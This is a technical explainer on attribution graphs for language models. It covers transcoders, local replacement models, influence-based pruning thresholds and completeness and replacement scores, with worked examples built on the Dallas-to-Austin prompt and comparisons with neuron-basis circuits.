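# Attribution graphs at adjustable levels of detail: pruning, supernodes and zoomable views

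## What is an attribution graph, and why is it shown in reduced form?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes are parts of the computation, such as a unit that is active when the text concerns Texas. Its edges are arrows whose size shows how much one part contributed to another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two companion papers from the AI company Anthropic introduced it in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. A free software library followed, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski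 and colleagues, 2025). It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

A complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so people work with reduced versions instead. What they can learn from these depends on what the reduction removed.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and outputs one further token at a time. It starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule in one line, where r is the residual stream, a the output of attention, m the output of the MLP and i the number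 of the layer:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Attention moves information between token positions. In a sentence about Dallas, it can carry information from the position of "Dallas" to the position of the last word, for use in predicting the next token. The attention pattern is how much each position takes from each earlier one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number, called its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities.

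### Features and the replacement model

Interpretability researchers mostly gave up on describing such a computation neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they are active on inputs with no evident connection. The usual explanation was superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Researchers get around this problem with a transcoder, a trained substitute for an MLP layer. Its encoder multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and sets every result below a threshold to zero. The remaining numbers are the activations of the transcoder's features. Its decoder then multiplies each active feature's activation by a fixed vector for that feature and adds up the results. The transcoder is trained to make this sum close to the real MLP layer's output, with a penalty on feature activity so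 that only a few features are active on any token. There are many more features than numbers in the residual stream (often 32 times as many or more, according to Hanna and colleagues), which allows each feature to be specific. To name a feature, researchers look at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose probability it raises.

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a concept that an ordinary transcoder would have to represent again at each layer.

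Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the most likely next token in a replacement with ten million features matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident. Errors in early layers also compound in later ones.

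A local replacement model, built to study one prompt, adds two corrections to the replacement model. It adds an error term to each layer's output, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. It also freezes the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream, at the values they had when the original model ran on the prompt. On that prompt, the local replacement model's outputs exactly match the original's, but it may compute them differently. A graph drawn from it is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervention, which means changing the activity of features in the running model and recording the effects.

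### Nodes and edges

The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the candidate output tokens. A feature active at two token positions counts as two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder can't be used to trace what produced them.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and its size is the activation of the source times the weight between the two:

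A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w adds up every linear route from the source's output to the target's input, either directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. Freezing leaves nothing nonlinear between one feature and the next, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has activation 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is 5 × 0.6 = 3. A "state" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, so the total input to the "Texas" feature is 4. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active with activation 4, and each edge leaving it is 4 times the corresponding weight. Negative edges like the one from the error node are common and mean that the source reduced the target's input.

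### The Dallas prompt

The standard example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

The graph contained the two steps. Features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the probability of capital cities in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both fed a "say Austin" group, which fed the output. The Dallas features also promoted Austin without passing through Texas, so the model did not rely only on the two-step route.

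The researchers then tested this on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second result is stronger evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain the answer "Sacramento".

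Dallas is a favourable case, though. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The diagram they published for Dallas, a handful of labelled boxes joined by arrows, is also much simpler than the graph the method first produces.

### Millions of edges

An average of 88 features were active on each token in the 18-layer model, compared with 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a 30-million-feature transcoder. At 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes. An edge can run from any feature to any other in a later layer at the same or a later position, so the graph can have roughly 1.5 million edges between features alone. Doubling the prompt's length nearly quadruples that number.

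Most of these edges are weak, and a small part of the graph usually accounts for most of the effect on the output. But even after pruning, which deletes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues were often left with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

There are three ways to bring the detail down: removing, merging, and showing on demand. They have different costs.

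Removal deletes nodes and edges. Those that remain are still accurate, but the edges into a feature no longer add up to its activation. If pruning deletes the "state" feature in the invented example above, the reader sees an edge of 3 going into a feature with activation 4 and cannot tell where the remaining 1 came from.

Merging combines nodes into a supernode without deleting any of them. A person or a program decides which nodes play a similar role on the prompt, so a dozen features related to Texas might become one box labelled "Texas". The reader can then no longer see which of those features affected the output, or whether two of them had opposite effects. The label also involves a judgement that does not come from the model or the transcoder.

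Showing parts of the graph on demand limits what is on the screen without changing the data. In the interface that comes with circuit-tracer, clicking a node shows the nodes that affect it most, the nodes it affects most, and the texts on which its feature is active. Users can also pin nodes, which then appear as a small graph in a separate pane. However, readers see only what they think to click on, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes a while to learn to use well.

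These operations usually come together. A typical user prunes the graph, clicks through what remains, pins a few dozen nodes and groups them.

### The smallest unit is a choice too

Even the full graph depends on what its makers chose as the smallest unit, so it isn't the plain truth about the model.

The kind of transcoder affects how much detail a graph shows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer version collapses this path into features in layer 1, which makes it much easier to read. But it also hides an interaction in the per-layer graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph has the mechanism wrong.

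The size of the transcoder also matters, because a larger one captures more of the computation but divides it into finer pieces than most readers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

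The more basic alternative is to build the graph from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the rest of their method would work unchanged. They preferred features because both kinds of transcoder beat neurons on every measure in their tests. However, they used a simple neuron baseline, which kept the neurons with activations above a fixed cut-off and set the others to zero.

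Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features had mostly used the output of the MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, and this alone made the circuits (the subgraphs that account for a behaviour) about a hundred times smaller. They also changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution. On a test of subject-verb agreement in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were then enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, with every other neuron held at its average value. With these changes, neurons performed about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct their own input. Because neurons are part of the original model, a graph of them also needs no error nodes for reconstruction failures.

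They also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the same model. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The results closely resemble what Lindsey and colleagues found with a different model and unit, which is encouraging, but the people who chose the neurons had set out to replicate those findings.

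More support came in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert sub-networks of another model and found that its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in their study promotes the token "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels.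 Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but its contribution is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

These studies undermine the old reason for ruling neurons out, but they don't settle which unit makes the better graph. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with the cross-layer transcoders used to build the original attribution graphs, and the other studies are more about single neurons than about graphs.

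Using neurons would not make the graphs small either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 series. The number still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. These counts overstate the size of a graph for a single prompt, because keeping all of a model's predictions intact is a stricter requirement than explaining one of them. But Arora and colleagues' circuit for one question about Dallas has 257 neurons, and they list as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

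## How does a threshold decide which nodes and edges stay?

Pruning software scores every node in the graph by its influence, which is how strongly the node affects the output through all the paths that lead there. It then keeps nodes, starting with the highest-scoring, until they account for a set share of the total score. That share is the threshold. The software then does the same with the edges between the remaining nodes. Ameisen and colleagues designed the procedure, and circuit-tracer uses it with a default threshold of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges.

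### Turning edges into shares

Raw edge sizes are hard to compare because an edge of 3 may be most of the input to one feature and a small fraction of the input to another. The first step is therefore to drop the minus signs and divide each edge by the sum of all edges into the same target. In the earlier invented example, the inputs to the "Texas" feature were 3, 1.5 and −0.5. Without signs they add up to 5, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

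The shares go into a matrix A, a square table with a row and a column for every node. The row is the target t and the column is the source s:

A[t, s] = |edge from s to t| ÷ sum of |all edges into t|

Each row adds up to 1, unless the node has no inputs, in which case the row is all zeros.

A small graph for the Dallas prompt, again with invented numbers, is enough to follow the rest by hand:

- "Texas" takes 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from error.
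- "Say a capital" takes 0.9 from "capital" and 0.1 from error.
- "Austin", the output, takes 0.5 from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital", 0.1 from "Dallas" and 0.1 from error.

A single error node stands in for the many in a real graph, and the example ignores whatever feeds "Dallas" and "capital".

### Why indirect paths count

"Dallas" directly supplies only 0.1 of the input to "Austin", no more than the error node does. But it also supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", which supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin". The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, so this path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct edge gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.5. "Capital" has no direct edge to the output, so a ranking by direct edges would give it zero, although one of the two main routes starts there.

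The same thing happens in real graphs. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". According to Ameisen and colleagues, the features for the word "Analytics" affect this answer mostly through later features that promote A as the second letter, then "DA", then "DAG". Ranking features by their direct edges would probably keep these later features and drop the ones for "Analytics".

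Multiplying A by itself finds all the two-step paths at once. The entry of A² for "Austin" and "Dallas" goes through every node that could lie between them, multiplies the two shares, and adds up the results. A³ does this for three-step paths, and so on. The full influence matrix B is the sum over all lengths:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Edges run only forward through the model, so no path can loop back, and the sum stops at the longest path. In the small graph it stops after A². The expression on the right gives the same answer with a single matrix inversion.

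Each output token has its own row in B, which lists how much every node influences that token. The influence of a node s is the average of these rows, weighted by the probability p(o) that the model gives each output token o:

influence(s) = sum over o of p(o) × B[o, s]

By default, circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. Hanna and colleagues gave a version of the Dallas prompt to Gemma 2 (2B), a small open model from Google, which assigned 44.1% to "Austin", 7.7% to "not" and 5.3% to "the". A path to "Austin" would therefore count nearly six times as much as an equally strong path to "not".

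A correct implementation follows the paper's prose, because the printed pseudocode multiplies B and the probabilities in the wrong order. With targets as rows, the pseudocode computes the outputs' influence on each node, which is always zero.

### Cutting the nodes

If "Austin" is the only output, the scores come out as follows.

| Node | Direct | Through other nodes | Influence | Running share of total |
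|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Texas | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Say a capital | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 72% |
| Capital | 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.27 | 87% |
| Error | 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13 | 0.23 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.8 rather than 1 because a path counts once for every node it passes through. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" adds to the influence of both nodes. So a node threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the remaining nodes explain 80% of the output. The completeness score, a separate measure, comes closer to measuring that share.

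The printed rule keeps a node if the running share, including that node, is no higher than the threshold. At 0.8 it keeps "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", but drops "capital" because including it would bring the share to 87%. At 0.7 it also drops "say a capital". The remaining graph is a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which doesn't show that the word "capital" played any part.

The circuit-tracer documentation describes a slightly different rule. According to Hanna and colleagues, the library keeps the smallest set of nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold, so it includes the node that brings the total to or past the threshold. Under this rule, "capital" stays at a threshold of 0.8 and "say a capital" stays at 0.7. One node more or less makes little difference in a graph of hundreds, but it can change the interpretation of a graph of five.

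Output nodes have to be exempt from pruning under either rule. They have no outgoing edges, so their influence is zero and they would otherwise be pruned first.

### Cutting the edges

Suppose the software applies the library's rule at 0.8, which removes only the error node. It then recalculates the shares among the nodes that are left. "Texas" gets all its remaining input from "Dallas", and "say a capital" gets all its input from "capital". "Austin" gets 0.56 from "Texas", 0.33 from "say a capital" and 0.11 from "Dallas".

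The score of an edge is its share of the target's input times the target's influence. For an output node, which has no influence of its own, the software uses its probability instead. The five edges then score:

- "Texas" to "Austin": 0.56 × 1 = 0.56
- "Dallas" to "Texas": 1 × 0.56 = 0.56
- "Say a capital" to "Austin": 0.33 × 1 = 0.33
- "Capital" to "say a capital": 1 × 0.33 = 0.33
- "Dallas" to "Austin": 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

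The first four edges make up 94% of the total. All five stay at the default edge threshold of 0.98, but at 0.9 the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" disappears. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a shortcut, and a graph without it would suggest that the model relied only on two-step reasoning.

Because an edge's score includes its target's influence, all the edges into a minor node can fall below the threshold, even when the node has only one input. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing the knowledge stored in a model, avoids this by ranking the sources separately for each target. It keeps each node's top sources up to a cumulative threshold, then removes nodes that no longer feed anything. The drawback is that it keeps edges into nodes that matter little to the output.

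With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically ended up with about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges, depending on the length of the prompt. The node threshold probably accounts for most of both reductions. An edge stays only if both of its nodes stay, so if edges were spread evenly, deleting nine-tenths of the nodes would cut the edges by a factor of 100. The edge threshold would then account for the remaining factor of five.

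### Where the default numbers come from

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. People also use other values. The Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to from their paper opens at a node threshold of 0.6, and a Spanish example about Michael Jordan opens at 0.7.

Different thresholds can keep largely different edges. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same attribution graphs with nine pairs of thresholds, using 50 short factual prompts for Gemma 2 (2B) and 20 for Llama 3.2 (1B). On average, two prunings of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges. That figure overstates the usual disagreement, because Parekh chose pairs with opposing effects. For example, thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges leave few nodes but many edges, while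 0.9 for nodes and 0.95 for edges do the reverse.

When both thresholds rise together, the smaller graphs are mostly contained in the larger ones, but the difference in size can be very large. In one comparison of three such settings, the strictest (0.6 and 0.95) kept 625 edges, 2.5% as many as the loosest (0.9 and 0.99). Those 625 edges accounted for 78% of the absolute edge weight in the full graph, so most of the edges that the looser setting added were weak.

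Parekh proposes pruning the graph at several settings and reporting how often each edge survives. Edges present in every version form the core, those in at least half are alternatives worth mentioning, and the rest count as noise. In a grid of 25 settings, the average influence of edges that survived every time was about 70 times that of edges that survived only once. The extra prunings added only about 5% to the running time, because the software computes the full graph once. But an edge can survive every setting and still be wrong, because all the versions come from the same graph and the same scoring method.

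### What the ranking ignores

One weakness of that scoring is that it ignores the signs of edges, so the ranking treats promotion and suppression alike. The edges that remain keep their signs, so a reader can still see whether a feature promotes or suppresses the next one.

Taking absolute values has the advantage of keeping nodes that work by suppression. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for building and labelling graphs of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B's graph for the Dallas question, the system found a group labelled "not southern capitals". Switching the group off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. If a group acted only by suppression, its effect would then not be counted, and the group would probably disappear from the graph.

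The disadvantage is that effects which cancel in the model add up in the score. Suppose a feature raises "Austin" by 2 through one intermediate feature and lowers it by 2 through another. Switching the feature off would leave "Austin" unchanged, yet both paths count towards the feature's influence. The same problem arises within a single node. If a feature receives inputs of 10 and −9.5, each gets about half the credit, although they sum to only 0.5.

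Influence is therefore better understood as a measure of how much attribution passes through a node than as a prediction of what removing the node would do. A high score is a reason to look at a node, but the signs on its edges are needed to tell whether its effects are positive or negative.

### Building less of the graph on long prompts

So far the software has built the whole graph before cutting it, which takes a lot of computation for long prompts. Finding a node's inputs requires a backward pass, a calculation that runs from the node back through the model. Every active feature needs its own pass, and longer prompts have more active features.

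The adaptive version builds only the parts of the graph that seem to matter. It starts from the output nodes and finds their inputs. It then estimates the influence of every node seen so far, treating unexplored nodes as if they had no inputs, like error nodes. It picks the most influential unexplored nodes, finds their inputs, updates the estimates, and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes.

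On the small graph, the software first finds the inputs of "Austin". The estimated influence of "Dallas" is only 0.1, because the software hasn't yet found the inputs of "Texas". "Texas" has the highest estimate, 0.5, so the software explores it next, which raises the estimate for "Dallas" to its full value of 0.5. The software then explores "say a capital" and finds "capital".

As the example shows, the estimates start too low and can only rise. If a feature acts through many weak intermediate steps, its estimate may never rise far enough for the software to explore it, because the search reaches its limit before exploring those steps. The default limit is 7,500 feature nodes, according to the documentation of circuit-tracer 0.5.0. With 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, a prompt would reach that limit after about 32 tokens. For prompts much longer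 than a sentence or two, some of the selection therefore happens before the user sets any threshold.

### Other ways to cut

Earlier methods decided what to remove by experiment. ACDC, published in 2023, goes through the connections between a model's components one at a time. It overwrites what a connection carries, reruns the model, and removes the connection for good if the output hardly changes. This tests the real model directly, but a graph with 1.5 million edges would need about 1.5 million runs. Later researchers used gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once, which is much faster but less accurate. Others trained a weight for each connection so that the model kept its behaviour with as few connections as possible. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) removes nodes instead of edges, partly so that it can remove units smaller than whole components.

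Attribution graphs don't need this search because their edge sizes are already exact for the local replacement model. Pruning only requires arithmetic on those sizes, so a user can try a new threshold without running the language model again.

A cumulative threshold isn't the only option even so. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues apply a fixed cut-off to each neuron. They take the sum of the five highest logits as the target and compute

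score = activation × rate at which the target changes with that activation

A neuron stays if its score exceeds 0.005 times the target. If the target is the sum of the five logits and equals 100, the neuron's score must exceed 0.5. Like influence, the score includes indirect paths, but it keeps their signs, so paths with opposite signs cancel.

The two rules fail in different situations. If a thousand neurons contribute 0.1% each, none passes the fixed cut-off and the graph is empty, while a cumulative threshold of 0.8 keeps 800 of them. If four neurons supply 80% of the total and a fifth supplies 5%, the cumulative threshold drops the fifth and the fixed cut-off keeps it. A fixed cut-off suits someone who wants every contribution above a certain size, and a cumulative threshold suits someone who wants most of the total covered. Neither rule controls how many nodes the reader has to look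 at.

### Does influence predict what matters in the model?

All of this depends on whether nodes with high influence matter more. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn in the original model and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output, and then its activation.

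In a second test, the researchers switched off one feature, measured how much each downstream feature changed, and compared these changes with the first feature's influence on each downstream feature. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had low influence but a large effect, the combination for which pruning would remove something important.

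This is decent support for the ranking, but the second result partly follows from the experiment's setup. The experiment held attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about their interventions in general, which they say really test the knock-on effects further along. The comparison also ignored whether effects were positive or negative, because influence has no sign. Both tests switched off one feature at a time, whereas pruning removes most of the graph at once, and many features with negligible individual effects may have a larger effect together.

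Parekh ran a different kind of test on 20 prompts and got a result that is harder to reconcile with these. Parekh copied the activations of selected nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The nodes in the core circuit moved it by 19.4 on average, the same number of randomly chosen nodes by 6.8, and nodes chosen to match the core in influence by only 1.6. If influence were a reliable guide, the matched nodes should have moved the output almost as far as the core did, and much further than the random nodes. Parekh doesn't explain why they did worse, and with so few prompts the result may be a quirk of how the matching worked.

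Weak nodes can also matter in ways that a ranking by size misses. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator that sometimes gives an object the wrong colour. On the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for the colour blue contained a few features for red, with attributions 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the main features. The researchers suspected that these weak features caused the colour to leak, so they strengthened them across 16 prompts that each had a red and a blue object, with five images per prompt. The blue object turned red in 25% of the images, and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. This doesn't prove that the features cause the fault at their normal strength. Still, someone investigating the fault would want to see them, and a threshold removes such weak nodes first.

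## How much is lost at each threshold?

Ameisen and colleagues measure what survives pruning with two scores, each from 0 to 1. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, weighted by how much each node affects the output. The replacement score is the share of the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through those features alone. Both scores count a removed node as an error, so removing a feature lowers them just as if the transcoder had failed to reproduce it.

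### Working out the scores

Completeness is a weighted average:

completeness = sum of (weight(t) × kept share(t)) ÷ sum of weight(t)

The sums cover every node t that is still in the graph and has inputs. The kept share is the fraction of the node's input that comes from the remaining tokens and features. The weight is the node's influence, or its probability if it is an output node.

Three nodes in the small Dallas graph have inputs. Before pruning, they contribute as follows:

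- "Austin" has weight 1 and a kept share of 0.9, which gives 0.9.
- "Texas" has weight 0.5 and a kept share of 0.8, which gives 0.4.
- "Say a capital" has weight 0.3 and a kept share of 0.9, which gives 0.27.

The completeness score is 1.57 ÷ 1.8 = 0.87.

The replacement score is the total strength of the paths that run from tokens to the output. Every complete path starts at either a token or an error node, and because each node's input shares add up to 1, the strengths of all complete paths also add up to 1. If "Dallas" and "capital" stand in for the tokens, three paths count toward the score. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.4, the direct path from "Dallas" has 0.1, and the path from "capital" through "say a capital" has 0.27. The replacement score is therefore 0.77, and paths from the error node account for the other 0.23.

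Now suppose pruning removes "say a capital". The kept share of "Austin" drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and completeness falls to (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. Replacement falls to 0.50, because the only path from "capital" went through the removed node. The other shares don't change. Rescaling them to add up to 1, as the software does before it cuts edges, would hide the loss.

| Removed from the small graph | Completeness | Replacement |
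|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| "Capital" | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| "Say a capital" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Capital" and "say a capital" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "Texas" | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Removing "capital" lowers the replacement score as much as removing "say a capital" does, but it lowers the completeness score less. The completeness score still gives "Austin" credit for its input from "say a capital", even though nothing in the graph explains that group any more. Ameisen and colleagues call this partial credit, whereas the replacement score counts only complete explanations. Once "capital" has been removed, also removing "say a capital" doesn't lower the replacement score any further. Removing the error node changes neither score, because it already counted as an error.

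These figures leave out nodes without inputs, such as token and error nodes. Counting those nodes as fully explained would raise the intact graph's completeness from 0.87 to 0.92. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated using the same convention.

Both scores also ignore signs, as the influence ranking does. The earlier feature has inputs of 10 and −9.5, which total 0.5. If pruning removes the source of the negative input, the feature's kept share is 51%, which looks like a moderate loss. But the remaining edge is 20 times the true total, so a reader who saw only that edge would greatly overestimate how strongly the feature is driven.

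### What each further cut costs

Ameisen and colleagues published the completeness of one graph at four node thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG". The last column of the table shows the completeness lost per node removed at each step.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness | Nodes removed in this step | Loss per removed node |
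|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 99 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 82 | 0.0016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 28 | 0.0043 |

On average, removing a node in the last step reduces completeness by about ten times as much as removing one between 0.95 and 0.9. Some increase is inevitable, because the software removes the least influential nodes first. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes two-fifths of the nodes with almost no loss of completeness. The two later steps reduce completeness by nearly the same amount, 0.13 and 0.12, but the step down to the default removes 82 nodes and the step below it removes only 28, so going below the default is the worse tradeoff on this prompt.

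Completeness is also lower than the threshold every time, by 0.07 to 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues say that a threshold is "very roughly speaking" the share of influence that pruning keeps, but here that estimate is about 0.1 too high.

This is one prompt with an unusually small graph. More generally, they report that the default settings lower completeness by about 20% while cutting nodes tenfold and edges 500-fold. It isn't clear whether this means 20 percentage points, which would take a score of 0.80 to 0.60, or a fifth of the starting score, which would take it to 0.64. Either way, the nine-tenths of nodes that are removed account for only a small part of the score, which is the main argument for pruning.

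Ameisen and colleagues used the scores to compare versions of the transcoder and to spot prompts on which the method does badly, not as targets to maximize.

### Loss from before pruning

Even a graph with every node in it usually scores below 1, because the error nodes are there from the start. How far below depends on the transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues give these scores before pruning:

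| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely, probably because errors compound along a path. If features and tokens explain 80% of each node's input, they explain about 64% of a path with two steps and 51% of one with three. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These are close to the actual replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

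If this is right, the cross-layer transcoder gets a higher replacement score mostly because its paths are shorter, and hardly at all because it explains each node better. The higher score is then less impressive than it looks, because cross-layer features shorten paths by merging steps. A graph can therefore raise its score by leaving out a step that the model takes, as may have happened on the Copenhagen prompt.

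Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues improved the scores most by switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably loses more at this stage than the 18-layer model, because its largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest.

The loss from pruning adds to the loss already present in the unpruned graph. Suppose default pruning lowers the score in the "telephone" example by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. Of the missing 0.36, 0.20 was missing before pruning, and raising the threshold cannot recover it. Someone who sees a low score should therefore compare it with the unpruned score before changing the threshold. If the unpruned graph scores 0.65, a better transcoder would help, but raising the threshold would only add nodes.

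Long prompts can also lose information when the software builds only part of the graph. The features it never explored count as errors, so a low score may come from the search limit. In its graphs of an image generator, *DifFRACT* collects the contributions of unexplored features in separate nodes from transcoder errors, so readers can see whether more computing time would help.

A graph of all the model's own neurons has no transcoder errors, so it would score 1 on both measures before pruning. Any drop below 1 would come from the choice of which neurons to keep. A pruned neuron graph and a pruned transcoder graph can therefore have the same completeness even if the threshold removed much more from one than from the other.

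### The same threshold on other models

The number of nodes a threshold keeps depends on how unevenly influence is spread across the graph. Researchers have applied the default thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98 to several kinds of graph, with very different results.

| Graph | Nodes before | Edges before | Reduction in nodes | Reduction in edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, language model (typical) | varies | up to millions | 10 times | 500 times |
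| Conversation of 14 turns, language model | 7,239 | 10.4 million | 5.6 times | 95 times |
| One feature in an image generator | 900–1,000 | 270,000–410,000 | 2.4 times | 10 times |

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) studies features that describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. It includes a conversation in which a chatbot refused a request, then complied, then produced degenerate text. The pruned graph of this conversation still had about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

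Both of the less familiar graphs were condensed before pruning. The conversation graph has one node per feature for each turn instead of each token. *DifFRACT* adds up each feature's contributions over all positions in the image, which typically reduces a graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. Much of what a threshold would have removed is probably gone by then. *DifFRACT* also keeps every error node and ranks text and image features separately, so its 0.8 threshold isn't quite the same rule.

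*DifFRACT* also measures the loss differently, by how far the remaining contributions to a feature are from adding up to its total input. Pruning raised the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable to a 20% loss of completeness, because the measures differ and the pruning was milder.

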